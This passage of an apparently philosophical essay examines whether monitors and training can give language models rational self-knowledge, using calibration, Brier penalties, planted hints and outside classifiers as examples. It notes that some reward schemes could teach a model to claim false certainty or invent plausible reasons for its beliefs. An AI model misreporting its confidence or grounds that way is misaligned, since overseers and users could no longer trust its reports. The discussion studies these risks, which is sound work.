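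If no condition is luminous, no monitor can always put a system in a position to know whether it is in the monitored condition. A belief about the bridge might rest partly on the notice's content and partly on its prose, and when the two matter about equally, a monitor with limited sensitivity could easily be wrong about which matters more. A computer can determine exactly whether a certain activation exceeds 0.5, but what a belief rests on is probably not so sharply defined. These limits are a problem only for a standard that requires perfect monitoring. The monitor in the source example misses 30 per cent of the errors it looks for and still removes about a third of the model's expected inaccuracy.

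### Rewarding good self-reports

Developers can train a model to monitor itself better. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident mistakes. After this training, the model expressed low confidence in most of the answers it got wrong. The training seems to have improved how the model put a signal it already had into words, without making its reasoning worse.

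Such training depends on comparing the model's confidence with the truth. If a model has a credence of 0.7 in its answer and the penalty is the Brier score, its expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so training favors the honest report. Rewards from people who like answers to sound confident would instead teach the model to claim certainty, while rewards from people who like modesty would teach it to hedge answers that it had every reason to trust. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on human feedback distorts models' internal probability estimates.

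Even when training rewards accurate reports of confidence, a model can become calibrated without much self-knowledge. It might learn to report 60 per cent confidence on every question about medieval history because it answers about 60 per cent of them correctly. Those reports would be calibrated for that kind of question without drawing on anything about how the model reached a particular answer.

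Training a model to report the grounds for its beliefs is harder, because there is usually no record of what those grounds are. People who rate a model's explanations can tell whether they are plausible but not whether they are true, so rewarding convincing explanations could make the model better at inventing reasons. To reward accurate explanations, developers would need cases where they had established the ground independently, for example by planting a hint and confirming that it changed the answer. The model might still learn to recognise planted hints without getting better at explaining its ordinary beliefs.

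### Whether an outside monitor counts

Suppose engineers attach a classifier to one of two identical copies of a model, and only the engineers can see its readings. They withhold the answers that the classifier marks as doubtful, so people who use that copy encounter fewer errors. But the two copies have the same perspective, so their beliefs are equally rational by the definition of internalism. The monitor only makes users better informed, as does a receipt that only the user reads. Sánchez defends receipts on this ground, because the person who signs a financial report, not the model, has to answer for it.

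If the engineers instead add the reading to the model's input, for instance as a message that a classifier with a known record flagged its last answer as doubtful, the model has higher-order evidence. It is like a pilot whose altimeter shows that she is at risk of hypoxia. She can't reasonably ignore the altimeter just because it is outside her head. If the model lowers its credence by the right amount, an internalist can count the new credence as rational, even though an outside monitor helped make it so.

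The message gives the model a new ground without giving it reflective access to the old one. Suppose the model receives a message that its belief about the bridge rests on how the notice is written. The model learns this by testimony, as a patient learns her blood pressure from a doctor. A traditional access internalist would say that the original belief still failed the requirement, because the model could not have discovered the belief's basis by reflection. But the model now has a reason to look at the notice again. If it then bases its belief that the bridge is closed on what the notice says, that belief can meet the requirement.

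Engineers could also let the classifier adjust the model's credences directly, without sending it a message. When the classifier flagged a source, the model's credence would drop from 0.704 to 0.253. The model would be more accurate, but it would have no access to the reason for the change, just as Norman has no access to a reason for his clairvoyant beliefs.

One could object that the thinker is now the model and the classifier together. If an agent's stored notes can be part of the thinker, perhaps a classifier can too. Pollock's definition supports this, since he counts a state as internal if the mechanisms that direct reasoning can respond to it directly, wherever the hardware is. The classifier's readings would then be internal to the larger system even when the model receives no message about them. An access internalist would still ask whether the larger system could find out by reflection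 why its credence had dropped, which it could not do if only the engineers can open the log.
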